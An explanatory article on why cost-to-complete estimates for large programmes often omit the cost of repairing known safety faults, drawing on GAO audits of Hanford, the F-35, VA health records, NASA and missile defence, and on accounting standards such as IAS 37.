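# Known safety fixes in cost-to-complete estimates for large technology programmes and advanced AI

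## What a cost-to-complete estimate contains

A cost-to-complete estimate forecasts how much money a programme still has to spend before it finishes. Governments and companies use it to decide whether to continue with a submarine, a waste plant or a software system, and how much to budget for it. Estimators build the forecast from a list of remaining work. If the list leaves out the repair of a known safety fault, the forecast will be too low by the cost of that repair, even if everything else is priced correctly. Developers of advanced AI face a similar problem because they have to pay for testing before release, monitoring of models in use and security upgrades.

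In 2000, the US Department of Energy hired the engineering firm Bechtel to build a plant at Hanford, in Washington State, that would turn radioactive waste into glass. The Department and Bechtel had known since 2002 that flammable hydrogen could build up in the plant's tanks and pipes. They also had no proven way to keep the waste evenly mixed, which prevents the build-up. In May 2012, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, put the plant's total cost at $13.4 billion, against $4.3 billion in the original contract. GAO's *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2012) found that neither the Department nor Bechtel had fully estimated the cost of resolving these problems. A Department official told GAO that one option under study, an extra building to remove the largest solid particles before the waste reached the plant, could alone add $2 to $3 billion.

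### The parts of an estimate

The $13.4 billion is an estimate at completion, meaning money already spent plus the cost-to-complete estimate. Whether to continue depends mostly on the cost to complete, because the programme can't get back what it has spent.

The technical baseline and the work breakdown structure determine what goes into the forecast. The technical baseline is the agreed description of what the programme is building. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) defines it as the documents that describe a programme's purpose, system, performance characteristics and configuration. The work breakdown structure divides the product into parts and the parts into tasks, and estimators attach costs to the tasks. A known deficiency is a recorded shortfall against a safety or performance requirement that nobody has corrected. The system as it stands therefore differs from the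 baseline, and the repair needs its own place in the work breakdown.

A repair's place in the work breakdown affects how it is managed as well as its price. Under earned value management, a method of tracking spending against completed work, each item in the breakdown gets a responsible manager, a budget and a slot in the schedule, according to GAO's chapter *EVM Process*. A repair left out of the breakdown will usually have none of these.

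Most estimates and budgets also include money for things going wrong. Contingency is money in the estimate for uncertainty in identified work, such as the chance that welding the pipes takes more hours than planned. Management reserve is money held back for work nobody has yet identified. GAO lists accidents, errors and technical redirections among the reserve's uses and reports that programmes typically set aside 5 to 10 percent of the contract value. Managers keep the reserve outside the baseline against which they measure performance, so it belongs to no particular task. They can spend it only on work within the agreed scope, and not to offset overruns that have already happened.

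Neither contingency nor the reserve is a good way to fund a known repair. Contingency covers uncertainty in the cost of listed work, so it includes nothing for a repair that isn't listed. The reserve is for surprises, and a fault that engineers recorded years ago isn't one. A manager could still use the reserve for an in-scope repair, but that would leave less for real surprises.

### The estimate-at-completion formula

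The US Office of Management and Budget requires earned value management on major federal acquisitions that involve development. Earned value is the budgeted price of the work completed so far. If a task had a budget of 100 and the crew has finished it, the programme has earned 100, whatever the task really cost. Earned value divided by actual cost is the cost efficiency, which practitioners call the cost performance index. The standard formula, which GAO sets out in *Project Future Performance*, uses it to scale up the work that remains:

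Estimate at completion = actual cost + (total budget − earned value) / cost efficiency

For example, a programme with a total budget of $1,000 million might have completed work budgeted at $400 million and paid $500 million for it. Its efficiency would be 400/500, or 0.8. The remaining work is budgeted at $600 million, so at the same efficiency the cost to complete would be 600/0.8, or $750 million. Adding the $500 million already paid gives an estimate at completion of $1,250 million.

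Now suppose that inspectors found a safety fault last year, that the repair will cost 150, and that the work breakdown has no line for it. Work on the repair hasn't started, so actual cost is still 500 and earned value is still 400. The budget is still 1,000 because nobody has added the repair to it. The formula therefore still gives 1,250. The programme will need 1,400 in total, so its true cost to complete is 900, a fifth more than the reported 750.

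The formula works once the budget includes a line for the repair. At an efficiency of 0.8, a repair costing 150 adds 120 to the budget. The total budget becomes 1,120, and the estimate is 500 + 720/0.8 = 1,400. Reported progress falls from 40 percent to about 36 percent.

Past performance can't be used to find the missing work because the efficiency figure only compares what the finished tasks cost with their budgets. The formula applies that figure to the budget for the remaining tasks, and an unlisted repair affects neither the figure nor that budget.

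The formula makes some allowance for future repairs, because a long history of repairs will give a programme a poor efficiency figure. If crews redid bad welds and charged the hours to the welding account, efficiency fell, and the formula applies that lower efficiency to the remaining work. But this allows only for an average amount of rework in proportion to the listed work still to do. A redesign of the mixing tanks that nobody has begun has not affected the accounts, so the formula makes no specific allowance for it.

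A more pessimistic formula doesn't solve the problem either. GAO recommends calculating a range of estimates, because cost efficiency alone tends to give a best case. Once a programme is 20 percent complete, its cumulative efficiency typically changes by less than 10 percent, and mostly for the worse. To get closer to a worst case, analysts multiply cost efficiency by schedule efficiency, which is earned value divided by the value of the work planned to date. If the programme in the example should have completed 480 of work by now, its schedule efficiency is 400/480, or 0.83. Multiplying this by its cost efficiency gives 0.67, which puts the remaining work at 900 and the total at 1,400. This matches the true figure from before only by coincidence, because the estimate still leaves out the repair. The extra 150 is for lateness in the listed work, so if that lateness happens, the repair brings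 the total to 1,550.

GAO's feasibility check has the same weakness. Analysts divide the remaining budgeted work by the remaining money and compare the result with past efficiency. If the ratio is higher, the contractor is counting on working more productively than it has so far. In the example, the ratio is 600/750 = 0.8, which matches past efficiency, so an estimate of 1,250 looks realistic.

Some of the methods GAO describes could include the cost of the repair. Analysts can add to the forecast the cost of items in the programme's risk register, or build a new bottom-up estimate with technical advice from the team. Programme managers can also list expected rework as a separate work package when they set the budget. All of these methods depend on someone supplying knowledge of the fault that the cost data don't contain.

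### What GAO requires of a reliable estimate

GAO wrote its cost guide primarily for federal auditors, though agencies use it too. *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* divides the work into 12 steps, from defining the estimate's purpose to updating it with actual costs, and links 18 best practices to those steps. According to *The Four Characteristics of a Reliable Cost Estimate*, a reliable estimate is comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible. The 18 practices are grouped under these four characteristics.

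| Characteristic | Practices | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 4 | All life-cycle costs; a technical baseline that completely defines the programme, reflects the current schedule and is technically reasonable; a product-oriented work breakdown, traceable to the statement of work and detailed enough to prevent omissions and double counting; a record of all ground rules and assumptions that influence cost |
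| Well documented | 4 | Sources, reliability of the data and methods; enough explanation for an unfamiliar analyst to replicate the estimate; consistency with the technical baseline; evidence of management's review and acceptance |
| Accurate | 6 | Historical data from comparable programmes; proper adjustment for inflation; the best available method for each element; few, if any, minor mistakes; regular updates; explanations of differences between planned and actual cost |
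| Credible | 4 | Sensitivity analysis; risk and uncertainty analysis; cross-checks of major cost elements; an independent cost estimate by a group outside the acquiring organisation |

The four practices under "comprehensive" are the most relevant when an estimate omits a repair. The estimate has to cover the system's whole life, so it must include repairs scheduled after delivery. The technical baseline has to be reasonable, and a baseline that describes working mixers is hard to defend when tests haven't shown that they work. The work breakdown has to include the repair. Estimators also have to write down any assumption that a fault will go away at no cost or that somebody else will pay to fix it.

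GAO allows an estimate to leave something out and still count as comprehensive, provided that the exclusion is reasonable and the estimators identify, explain and document it. In June 2012 the Department of Energy announced that the new cost baseline for its Hanford waste treatment plant would leave out the pretreatment and high-level waste facilities, the two buildings with unresolved technical problems, because it needed more testing and analysis before it could price them. The Department was open about the exclusion, and a made-up number for the two buildings might have been worse, but a reader who took the new baseline for the price of a working plant would have been badly misled. The technical problems also continued to cost money after the Department stopped work on the pretreatment facility in 2012. By fiscal year 2018, as GAO reported in *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2020), the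 Department had spent another $752 million on that facility, mostly to preserve and maintain it, and about $400 million more on looking for alternatives.

The other three characteristics offer limited protection against omissions. Estimators can fully document every listed task and price each one from good historical data, yet still leave a repair off the list. A sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions in the model, so it can't test a repair that the model leaves out. An outside team preparing an independent cost estimate will probably repeat the omission if it works from the same technical baseline and task list, so auditors who apply the criteria also have to look at engineering records.

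### Completeness and accuracy

An estimate can be complete, in that it includes all the necessary work, but inaccurate because its prices are wrong. The US Navy's $128 billion estimate for the Columbia-class submarine programme included the labour but priced it too low. GAO said that the estimate "is not accurate because it relies on overly optimistic" reductions in labour costs, as Fortune (2019) reported. Five years later the builder, Electric Boat, was still forecasting a cost and schedule that depended on significant future improvement, according to Defense One (2024), although the submarine was 12 to 16 months late.

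Performance data are useful for exposing cost underestimates. On the airborne laser, a US missile defence programme, the contractor predicted no overrun at completion even though its finished work was already almost $300 million over budget. GAO used the earned value data to project a final overrun of between $400 million and almost $1 billion. There are no equivalent data for work that nobody has started or budgeted.

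The opposite failure is a precise but incomplete estimate. Suppose the estimators in the worked example carefully analysed the risks in the listed tasks and reported a total between 1,200 and 1,300 with 90 percent confidence. The range might be right for those tasks, but the programme would still need 1,400. A narrow range is, if anything, more dangerous here than a wide one, because it discourages people from asking what other costs there are.

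Incomplete estimates are common, at least among the programmes GAO has reviewed. In 2012 GAO reviewed the estimates of 16 major acquisition programmes and judged only one to be fully reliable. Many of the estimates left out some life-cycle costs. These findings don't show how often the missing costs were for safety repairs.

An estimate can also become incomplete with age. The US Department of Veterans Affairs is replacing the health record system in its hospitals, and in 2022 the Institute for Defense Analyses estimated the life-cycle cost at $49.8 billion, with $32.7 billion to put the system in place over 13 years and $17.1 billion for 15 years of upkeep. Users at the first hospitals had reported patient safety and reliability problems, and in 2023 the Department halted nearly all further installations to make improvements. It had still not updated the estimate by December 2025, as Harris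 (2025), a GAO director, told Congress in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. *Electronic Health Records* (2025), an earlier GAO report, found about 1,800 requests for configuration changes that the Department had not addressed by February of that year. Some of them may be trivial, and the 2022 estimate may have included a general allowance for changes, but it can't include a specific line for a problem that users found in 2024. GAO classes regular updating under accuracy, but an estimate also needs it to be complete when new faults become known.

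A higher programme total does not mean that a repair has been funded. Britain's Ajax armoured vehicle has a noise and vibration fault, and 33 soldiers reported symptoms after operating it. In June 2026 the Public Accounts Committee's *Drift at the MoD* described a package of upgrades, Ajax 2, as being in development "at an unknown cost". The UK Defence Journal reported that the committee wanted the Ministry of Defence to state the cost of the modifications and the manufacturer's share. The programme's total later rose from £6.3 billion to £8.5 billion. According to LBC's *Troubled Ajax Army vehicle programme had serious safety failures, review finds*, the defence minister Luke Pollard said that the additional £2.2 billion was for "successor support required to maintain and operate Ajax", which describes upkeep rather than the modifications the committee had asked about.

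## Which known deficiencies belong in the estimate

The cost of repairing a known deficiency belongs in a cost-to-complete estimate if the programme is still committed to meeting the relevant requirement and the buyer may have to pay. Programmes can dispute whether a shortfall is a deficiency, whether the commitment still stands and who must pay.

### What counts as a known deficiency

The record that makes a deficiency known can be a test report, an inspection finding or a user's complaint that engineers have confirmed, and it doesn't have to include the cause. If a tank fails a mixing test and nobody knows why, the programme still has a known deficiency.

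US Department of Defense guidance, excerpted in MITRE's *Risk Management*, defines a risk as a possible future event with a probability above zero and below one. The Department's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2015) defines an "issue" as an event or situation that has already occurred or is certain to occur, and sets out a separate process for managing issues. A known deficiency is therefore an issue, although the harm it might cause is usually still a risk. At Hanford in 2012, for example, the lack of a proven way to keep the waste mixed was an issue that created a risk of a hydrogen explosion.

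Confusing the cost of a known repair with the risk of an accident makes the estimate wrong. Suppose a manager puts a $150 million repair in the risk register with a likelihood of 20 percent, because an accident is unlikely. Weighted by that likelihood, the repair appears in the forecast at $30 million. But the 20 percent is the chance of an accident, and the repair will cost $150 million whether or not one happens.

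A new requirement changes what the programme has promised. If a regulator tightens a rule this year, last year's estimate didn't need to include the cost of complying, and estimators should show that cost as a change to the technical baseline. Once the programme has adopted the requirement, any shortfall against it is a known deficiency. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003, the accident board recommended that NASA develop a way to inspect the shuttle's heat protection and make emergency repairs, as GAO's *Space Shuttle* (2004) recounts. NASA was working to carry out the recommendations, so the missing capability had become a deficiency, even though the shuttles themselves hadn't changed.

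Routine maintenance, such as replacing the batteries and gyroscopes on the Hubble Space Telescope, keeps a system within its requirements as parts wear out. A life-cycle estimate should include this work as upkeep. If maintenance falls so far behind that the system no longer meets a requirement, the overdue work becomes the repair of a known deficiency.

An unknown fault is one nobody has recorded, so estimators can't give it its own line and the programme has to rely on its management reserve. It becomes a known deficiency when somebody finds and records it.

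### The argument for including repairs

The argument for inclusion is that people use the estimate to decide whether to continue with the programme, so they need to know what it will cost to reach the promised state. If a known deficiency prevents the programme from reaching that state, dealing with it is part of the remaining work, and the estimate should include the cost. GAO's definition of a cost estimate supports this, since it refers to future costs "based on what is known today", and a recorded fault is known today.

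In the previous section's worked example, the programme reported a cost to complete of $750 million, but the true figure, including the missing repair, was $900 million. If the finished, repaired system would be worth $800 million to the buyer, finishing it would appear to bring a gain of $50 million but would actually bring a loss of $100 million. A buyer who relies on the reported figure is comparing the benefits of a repaired system with the cost of an unrepaired one.

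The first premise isn't true of every estimate. A finance office may only want to know how much cash the programme needs next year, and a repair that starts in five years doesn't belong in that figure. Decision-makers also sometimes act without an estimate. NASA cancelled its last planned shuttle mission to service Hubble in January 2004 largely on safety grounds, without having worked out what the mission would cost. But people can reuse a figure for a purpose it wasn't meant for. If next year's budget figure might be used in a debate about cancellation, it should come with a note of what it leaves out.

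The second premise is that the buyer still wants what the programme promised. A buyer might settle for less, and would then need a price for each version of the system. In the example, if the unrepaired system were worth $780 million, finishing it without the repair would gain the buyer $30 million and would be the better choice. Safety requirements limit the buyer's freedom to choose this, because the people harmed would often be soldiers, plant workers or neighbours rather than the buyer. Estimators who leave out the repair without saying so are making the choice on the buyer's behalf.

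The third premise is too broad. Some deficiencies are too minor to prevent the programme from reaching the promised state, and others can sometimes be resolved without a repair. Further tests may show that the system already meets the requirement, or operators may be able to meet it by changing a procedure. These options usually cost less than a redesign, but they still cost money. The estimate should therefore include the cost of whatever the programme intends to do and explain why that is expected to work. Some deficiencies may be impossible to fix at any price. In that case no figure will be right, and decision-makers need to be told that the promised state may be unattainable.

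### Hard cases

A waiver is a formal decision to accept a shortfall against a requirement. If someone with authority over the requirement grants a permanent waiver, what the programme must deliver has changed, and the cost of the repair drops out of the estimate. The programme may still have to pay for extra inspections or operating limits, and the system may be worth less. The repair cost should stay in the estimate if the waiver is temporary, because the repair is only postponed, or if a programme manager waives a requirement that only a regulator can change.

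Deferring a fix to an upgrade changes when the programme pays and from which account. If the original promise included the requirement, the repair is still part of the cost of keeping that promise. Paying later reduces the cost in today's money, but not by much. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, $150 million due in five years is equivalent to about $123 million now. If the upgrade also adds features that nobody originally promised, estimators have to count only the part that repairs the deficiency.

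If the contract makes the contractor responsible for a fix, the repair may cost the buyer very little. The estimate should still show the full cost of the repair and the contractor's expected contribution on separate lines. If a repair costs $150 million and the buyer expects to recover $100 million, a single entry of $50 million doesn't show that the buyer could have to pay up to the full $150 million if the contractor disputes the claim or goes bankrupt. The contractor's contribution also might not cover the buyer's own retesting or the cost of the delay.

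A fault can be diagnosed before anyone has designed a fix. In 2004, GAO asked NASA what a shuttle mission to Hubble would cost. The crew would have needed a way to inspect and repair the shuttle, and a way to be rescued, without relying on the International Space Station. NASA had no design for either, but it estimated that the mission would need an extra $1.7 to $2.4 billion for a launch in March 2007.

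NASA started with $425 million for the two missing capabilities and added 30 to 50 percent because the work was so poorly defined. That gave $260 to $300 million for inspection and repair and $293 to $338 million for rescue, or $553 to $638 million in total. If NASA had left these capabilities out because they had no design, the mission would have appeared to cost between $1.1 and $1.8 billion.

GAO criticised the lack of evidence for the figures. NASA couldn't supply supporting documents for the parts of the estimate that GAO checked, and an official said that the agency couldn't do a risk analysis without a design. NASA replied that the estimate was sound given how far it had defined the mission, but agreed that parts of the work were too immature to price by its normal procedures. (GAO found similar gaps in the evidence for NASA's estimate of the cost of returning the shuttle fleet to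 flight.)

NASA was right to enter a figure, but its range for the missing capabilities was probably much too narrow. The high end was only 15 percent above the low end, which is very little for something without a design. The $762 million gap between the low and high totals for the whole mission came mostly from the cost of keeping the shuttle in service for three more months, which NASA put at $401 million to $1,078 million. The missing capabilities accounted for only $85 million of the gap. NASA also said it hadn't examined whether engineers could have a design ready before Hubble stopped working, so the range made no allowance for a fix that came too late.

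### Pricing an uncertain repair

A better approach is to list the ways the repair could turn out and give each one a cost and a probability. Suppose engineers think there is a 60 percent chance that a simple modification will work, at a cost of $20 million. There is a 30 percent chance that they will have to replace a component for $50 million, and a 10 percent chance that they will have to redesign the system for $200 million. The expected cost is the sum of the costs weighted by their probabilities:

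Expected cost = (0.6 × 20) + (0.3 × 50) + (0.1 × 200) = 12 + 15 + 20 = $47 million

The most likely cost is $20 million, less than half the expected cost. Leaving the repair out of the estimate in effect sets its cost at zero, which the engineers don't consider possible. The redesign has only a 10 percent chance but contributes $20 million to the expected cost, more than either of the other outcomes. An estimator who asks only for the most likely figure will miss the redesign.

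These probabilities describe what the repair will cost, and they add up to 100 percent because the deficiency definitely exists. A zero-cost outcome belongs in the list only if there is a real chance that the system already meets the requirement and that someone can show this for free.

Expected cost works best for a programme with many repairs. For 20 independent repairs like this one, the expected total is $940 million, while the most likely costs add up to only $400 million. The uncertainty also shrinks relative to the expected cost. The standard deviation, which measures how far the result typically falls from the average, is about $53 million for one repair, more than the repair's expected cost. For 20 repairs it is about $236 million, a quarter of the expected total. This reduction depends on the repairs being independent. If they all rely on the same supplier or unproven technology,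 they may go wrong together, and the uncertainty will be much larger.

For a single repair, the expected cost isn't necessarily the right budget. A budget of $47 million would be enough in only 60 percent of cases. A budget of $50 million would be enough in 90 percent, but covering every case would take a total of $200 million. Decision-makers should therefore see the full list of outcomes as well as the average.

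### How accounting rules treat the same repair

Accountants face a similar question when a company owes somebody a repair of uncertain cost. Companies in many countries follow *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, a standard of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Under this standard, a company records a provision, meaning a liability of uncertain timing or amount, if it has a present obligation from a past event, will more likely than not have to pay, and can estimate the amount reliably.

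One of the standard's examples is a company that has to correct a serious fault in a major plant it built for a customer. The first attempt will most likely succeed, at a cost of 1,000. But if there is a significant chance that the company will need further attempts, it has to record more than 1,000.

The US rule is less demanding about the amount. According to KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), a company records the amount it expects to settle for and does not use expected-value techniques. If no amount in a range is a better estimate than the others, it records the lowest. It may also have to disclose a reasonably possible loss above that amount in the notes to the accounts. This guidance has not changed significantly for decades, according to Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees*.

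The table applies both rules to a repair that a company owes to a customer.

| | IAS 37 | US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Repair with a 60 percent chance of costing 20, 30 percent of 50 and 10 percent of 200 | More than 20, because the other outcomes are all higher; no fixed formula for a single obligation | Probably 20, as the amount the company expects to pay |
| Repair costing anything from 20 to 200, with every amount equally likely | 110, the midpoint | 20, the lowest amount |
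| Contribution from another party, where the company is liable for the whole cost | A separate asset, and only if receipt is virtually certain | Recorded if receipt is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount |

The IAS 37 approach to measurement is the better model for a cost-to-complete estimate, because recording the lowest figure in a range makes the total too low whenever a repair costs more than the minimum.

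Neither rule is a good guide to which repairs to include, because both cover what a company already owes, while a cost-to-complete estimate covers what a programme still needs. A company's accounts can follow the rules and still contain nothing for a repair that its engineers consider essential. Under IAS 37, a factory owner who has to fit smoke filters to keep operating records no provision for them, because the owner could avoid the expense by operating differently. An owner may therefore not have to record the cost of repairing a fault in its own plant, even though a builder that sold a plant with the same fault may have to. Public promises don't necessarily change this. In 2024 the committee that interprets the standards considered a manufacturer that had publicly committed to cutting its emissions by at least 60 percent, and concluded that the manufacturer should not record the future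 cost of the cuts when it made the promise.

The IASB is revising IAS 37. One proposal would require companies to count both the extra costs of meeting an obligation and a share of other directly related costs. The board has tentatively limited this to obligations to provide goods or services, according to the IASB's *Plan for completing redeliberations* (2026). The changes are not final, so the existing text still applies.

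### Objections to including repairs

Nobody can know exactly what a repair will cost before engineers have designed it, which is a good reason to give a range. Under IAS 37, companies must assume that they can estimate a range of outcomes except in "extremely rare cases". Even a rough range can be informative. In the example, the expected cost would be $38 million if the chance of a redesign were 5 percent instead of 10, and $65 million if it were 20 percent, assuming the chance of the simple modification changed to make up the difference. The engineers may disagree about which figure is right, but both are far above zero. If they can't agree on a range, the estimate should list the repair as unpriced and give the reason, so that nobody mistakes the total for the full cost.

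Another worry is that people will spend whatever money the estimate sets aside. A contractor who knows that the buyer has allowed $47 million for a repair has little reason to offer to do it for $20 million. This seems plausible, but the buyer can publish one total for several repairs and keep the breakdown confidential. IAS 37 similarly lets a company withhold details in extremely rare cases where disclosure would seriously harm its position in a dispute, although the company still has to describe the dispute in general terms.

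Another risk is that managers will spend the money on something else. Companies can use a provision only for the expenses they created it to cover, and they have to report how much they used and how much they released unused. A programme could adopt the same rules for its repair allowances. But a provision is an accounting entry that doesn't set aside any cash, so somebody outside the project team would also need to approve each release of money.

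The most serious objection is that people will stop recording faults if every record raises the programme's estimated cost. A manager who fears cancellation has a motive to keep the list short. *Risk Management* (2017), a set of slides for practitioners, lists fear of identifying risks as an obstacle to risk management, on the reasoning that nobody can blame people for what they don't know. The slides don't show how often people keep quiet for this reason, but the incentive is real. If engineers hide a fault to protect the budget, the estimate will be no more complete than before and the system may be more dangerous, because the people who could fix the fault won't know about it.

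Programmes can weaken this incentive by separating the recording of faults from the pricing. Engineers should be able to record a fault without giving a price or asking the programme manager's permission, and a different group can estimate the cost later. Programmes can also price small faults as a group. If a programme has 1,000 minor faults that cost an average of $20,000 each to fix, the estimate needs one line of $20 million, and recording another fault adds only $20,000. The Department of Veterans Affairs could have priced the roughly 1,800 outstanding requests for changes to its health record system this way, by costing a sample. Pooling doesn't remove the incentive to keep quiet about a fault that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars to repair, so engineers need to be able to report faults of that size to somebody whose budget doesn't depend on the estimate.

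## How the cost of known fixes gets left out

An estimate can leave out the cost of repairing a fault that engineers have openly recorded. Audits of large US programmes show five ways this happens: estimators assume the repair won't be needed, managers put it off to a later phase, one office expects another to pay, somebody closes the record without repairing the fault, or planners schedule the work as if every test will succeed.

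### Exclusion by assumption

In June 2003, four months after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA estimated that upgrading the remaining shuttles and keeping them flying until 2020 would cost $300 to $500 million a year, or $5 to $8 billion in total. The estimate covered the projects NASA had planned for 2004 and 2005 and about 20 others that it might carry out later. It didn't include a system for the crew to escape from a failing shuttle. NASA was considering eight designs, which would have cost between $1 billion and $3.9 billion, and three more that nobody had fully assessed.

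GAO ran its own simulation of the estimate and found the yearly range reasonable for the projects it covered. With an escape system, the total would have been between $6 billion and $11.9 billion. The most expensive design would have used nearly eight years of upgrade money even at the highest spending rate, so managers couldn't have paid for it by trimming other projects.

NASA argued that it couldn't foresee its budget needs more than three to five years ahead, and that assessing a major upgrade could take two years. It preferred to base the later years on broad estimates instead of lists of projects. GAO replied that a broad estimate couldn't replace costing the needs NASA had already identified. GAO's argument was stronger, because NASA already had a rough price for each of the eight designs. It could have added a line showing a cost of zero if it built none of them and up to $3.9 billion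 if it built any.

The missing escape system was less clearly a known deficiency. A NASA official told GAO that the agency would develop firmer costs if it or Congress made crew escape a major priority, which suggests that NASA had not yet committed to an escape system. Until a programme commits to a fix, estimators should price it as an option and keep it out of the main total. NASA never had to decide, because in January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the shuttle would retire in 2010.

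### Deferral to a later phase

In 2008 the US F-35 fighter programme identified problems with the aircraft's supply of power and cooling, which make the engine work harder than its designers intended and wear out sooner. By 2025 the programme had awarded only early contracts for a fix, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Officials estimate that the extra wear has added $38 billion to the F-35's lifetime cost.

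The usual argument for deferring a repair can be wrong because it assumes that the fault costs nothing until it is repaired. In the previous section's example, putting off a $150 million repair for five years saved about $27 million in today's money. But if the fault causes $10 million of extra wear each year, five years of wear cost about $45 million in today's money, and the programme ends up $18 million worse off.

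Deferral also makes estimates harder to compare. In 2018 the F-35 programme planned to deliver a package of 66 upgrades, called Block 4, by 2026. Its estimated cost rose from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021. The programme is now reducing the package to what it can deliver by 2031 without an upgraded engine. It is dropping some of the other upgrades and moving the rest to later efforts that it hasn't yet defined. When GAO reported in September 2025, the smaller package had no cost estimate. If the new estimate is below $16.5 billion, the difference may look like a saving, even though the programme still intends to do much of the work it removed.

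The health record system at the US Department of Veterans Affairs is a closer example of a deferred repair than Block 4, which consists mostly of new capabilities. MeriTalk's *VA Says It Knew Oracle EHR Was Not Fully Section 508-Compliant* reported that the Department knew when it acquired the system that the software did not fully meet federal rules on access for disabled people. In November 2026 the Department's Secretary, Doug Collins, wrote that redesigned screens would solve the problem after a move to a new cloud service, but he gave no date for the redesign or the move. He said that the contractor, Oracle, was making interim fixes at no additional cost under the existing contract. Outsiders will find that claim hard to check, because the contract's ceiling has risen from about $10 billion to nearly $27 billion.

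### Transfer to another account

In 2018 the Department of Veterans Affairs told Congress that the health record system would cost $16.1 billion over ten years: $10 billion for the main contract, $4.3 billion for computer equipment and networks, and $1.8 billion for management. The hospitals also needed new wiring, cabling and cooling before they could use the system. At the first hospital due to receive it, inspectors found ungrounded computer equipment, which increases the risk of fatal shocks and fires.

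The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the Department's hospitals, estimated in June 2019 that the building work would cost $2.7 billion. It gave this figure to the office in charge of the new system, which left it out of the total it reported to Congress. According to an investigation report by the Department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), *Deficiencies in Reporting Reliable Physical Infrastructure Cost Estimates for the EHRM Program* (2021), officials said that VHA was responsible for paying and that many of the buildings had needed the work for years.

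The inspector general didn't accept this. The system couldn't run properly without the upgrades, and the Department's own guidance says a life-cycle estimate should include every cost, whoever pays. The office's reports to Congress were also misleading. Seven of the eight submitted between May 2019 and January 2021 said that the infrastructure figure included "physical infrastructure at VA medical centers and other sites". A member of Congress who read them carefully would have concluded that the $16.1 billion already covered the building work.

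The officials had a point about the age of the buildings. If a hospital would have replaced its cabling in 2028 anyway, the new system adds only the cost of doing it sooner. But that is a reason to show the full cost and note how much of it the hospitals would have paid without the new system.

VA OIG's *Unreliable Information Technology Infrastructure Cost Estimates* (2021) found that the estimate also left out nearly $2.5 billion for computers, phones, networks and medical devices. The programme office expected two other parts of the Department to pay for this equipment but had no formal agreement with either. Together with the $2.7 billion omitted for building work, this comes to $5.2 billion, about a third of the reported total. The true figure may have been higher, because the auditors calculated that the amount for building work could be too low by as much as $1 billion.

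An office that expects another office to pay for upgrades also assumes that the other office has the money. In 2020 the hospitals' branch had a $21.2 billion maintenance backlog, and the upgrades had to compete with it for the same funds.

The Department accepted the inspector general's recommendations and promised an independent estimate that would include the building work. The Institute for Defense Analyses produced its $49.8 billion estimate in 2022. Some of the money for preparing hospitals still comes from the maintenance budget. Vaidya's *VA to pour $1B into EHR upgrades* reported that in 2026 the Department planned to spend $1 billion of that budget on the record system and site preparation.

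The Department's figure for the total has kept changing. FedScoop's *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* put it at roughly $48 billion, with $37 billion for installation through 2031 and $11 billion for upkeep. In November 2026, Oliverio's *VA raised Oracle’s contract cap to $27B* put it at $56.5 billion and reported that federal auditors were still waiting for the records behind that figure. Without those records, they can't confirm that the total now includes all of the building work. GAO was also still waiting for an updated independent estimate in August, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges VA to Implement Remaining EHR Recommendations*. Meanwhile, the Department installed the system at 13 sites during 2026, as Harris told Congress.

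A buyer can also wrongly expect the contractor to pay for fixes. FedScoop reported that Oracle executive Mike Sicilia told a Senate committee in 2022 that the company would absorb the cost of "performance or workflow" issues above the original $10 billion ceiling. The ceiling has since nearly tripled. Collins attributed the higher costs to a two-year delay and new requirements, so the increase may not include any repairs Oracle had promised to fund.

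The US Missile Defense Agency moved costs on a larger scale. Each missile defence system it develops comes in several versions, each with its own cost baseline. When the agency closed one version's baseline, its policy allowed it to move any remaining costs to the next version. It also left out of its estimates the share of upkeep costs paid by the Army, Navy and Air Force, which is most of the total upkeep. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2022) traced the costs of three systems.

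| System | Change from planned cost, as the agency presented it | After tracing costs moved between versions | After adding costs moved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN/TPY-2 radar | $11.5 billion lower | $0.75 billion lower | $4.8 billion higher |
| Ground-based Midcourse Defense | Nearly $11 billion lower | $0.2 billion higher | At least $2.3 billion higher |
| Terminal High Altitude Area Defense | $8.5 billion lower | $1.2 billion higher | $3.2 billion higher |

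An apparent saving of about $31 billion was really an increase of at least $10 billion. Most of the costs moved to the armed services were for upkeep, so the table doesn't show how much safety work was missing. But a repair that was unfinished when a baseline closed could have been left out in the same way. The figure for Ground-based Midcourse Defense also leaves out more than $2 billion spent on a new version of the part of the interceptor that strikes the incoming warhead. That project, which the Department of Defense cancelled in 2019, never had a baseline.

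The agency disclosed that it left out the armed services' costs. Congress had required it to describe those costs, and officials told GAO that the disclosure met this requirement. Readers can tell from such a statement that the total is incomplete, but they can't use it to work out the real one. GAO recommended that the agency report total system costs and compare each programme with its original baseline. The Department of Defense rejected both recommendations, but Congress made them law in December 2022. The agency has followed them since April 2024, according to GAO.

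### Closure on paper

Lockheed Martin has delivered every batch of F-35s with what the programme calls major variances, meaning the aircraft don't fully meet the contract specification. Some parts crack or corrode earlier than expected, come loose, or need replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. GAO found that by March 2025 the programme had recorded 830 separate variances, of which 475 were still open, some after 15 years. The programme said it planned to close them all eventually but had no date for this.

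Some of the 355 closed variances still need repairs. The programme closes a variance once Lockheed Martin has corrected the production line and started to fix the delivered aircraft. If 1,000 delivered aircraft each need a $100,000 repair, the programme can close the variance after the first few repairs, when nearly $100 million of work remains. An estimator who priced only the open variances would leave out that work.

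The programme also closes a variance if it accepts the fault in return for something else, such as a lower price. This can be a good deal for the buyer if, for example, a part wears out after 4,000 hours instead of 8,000 but the discount is large enough to cover the extra replacements. However, the discount reduces the cost of buying the aircraft, while the replacements add to the cost of maintaining it years later. Estimators have to include those replacements in the maintenance forecast, or the discount will appear to be a saving with no later cost.

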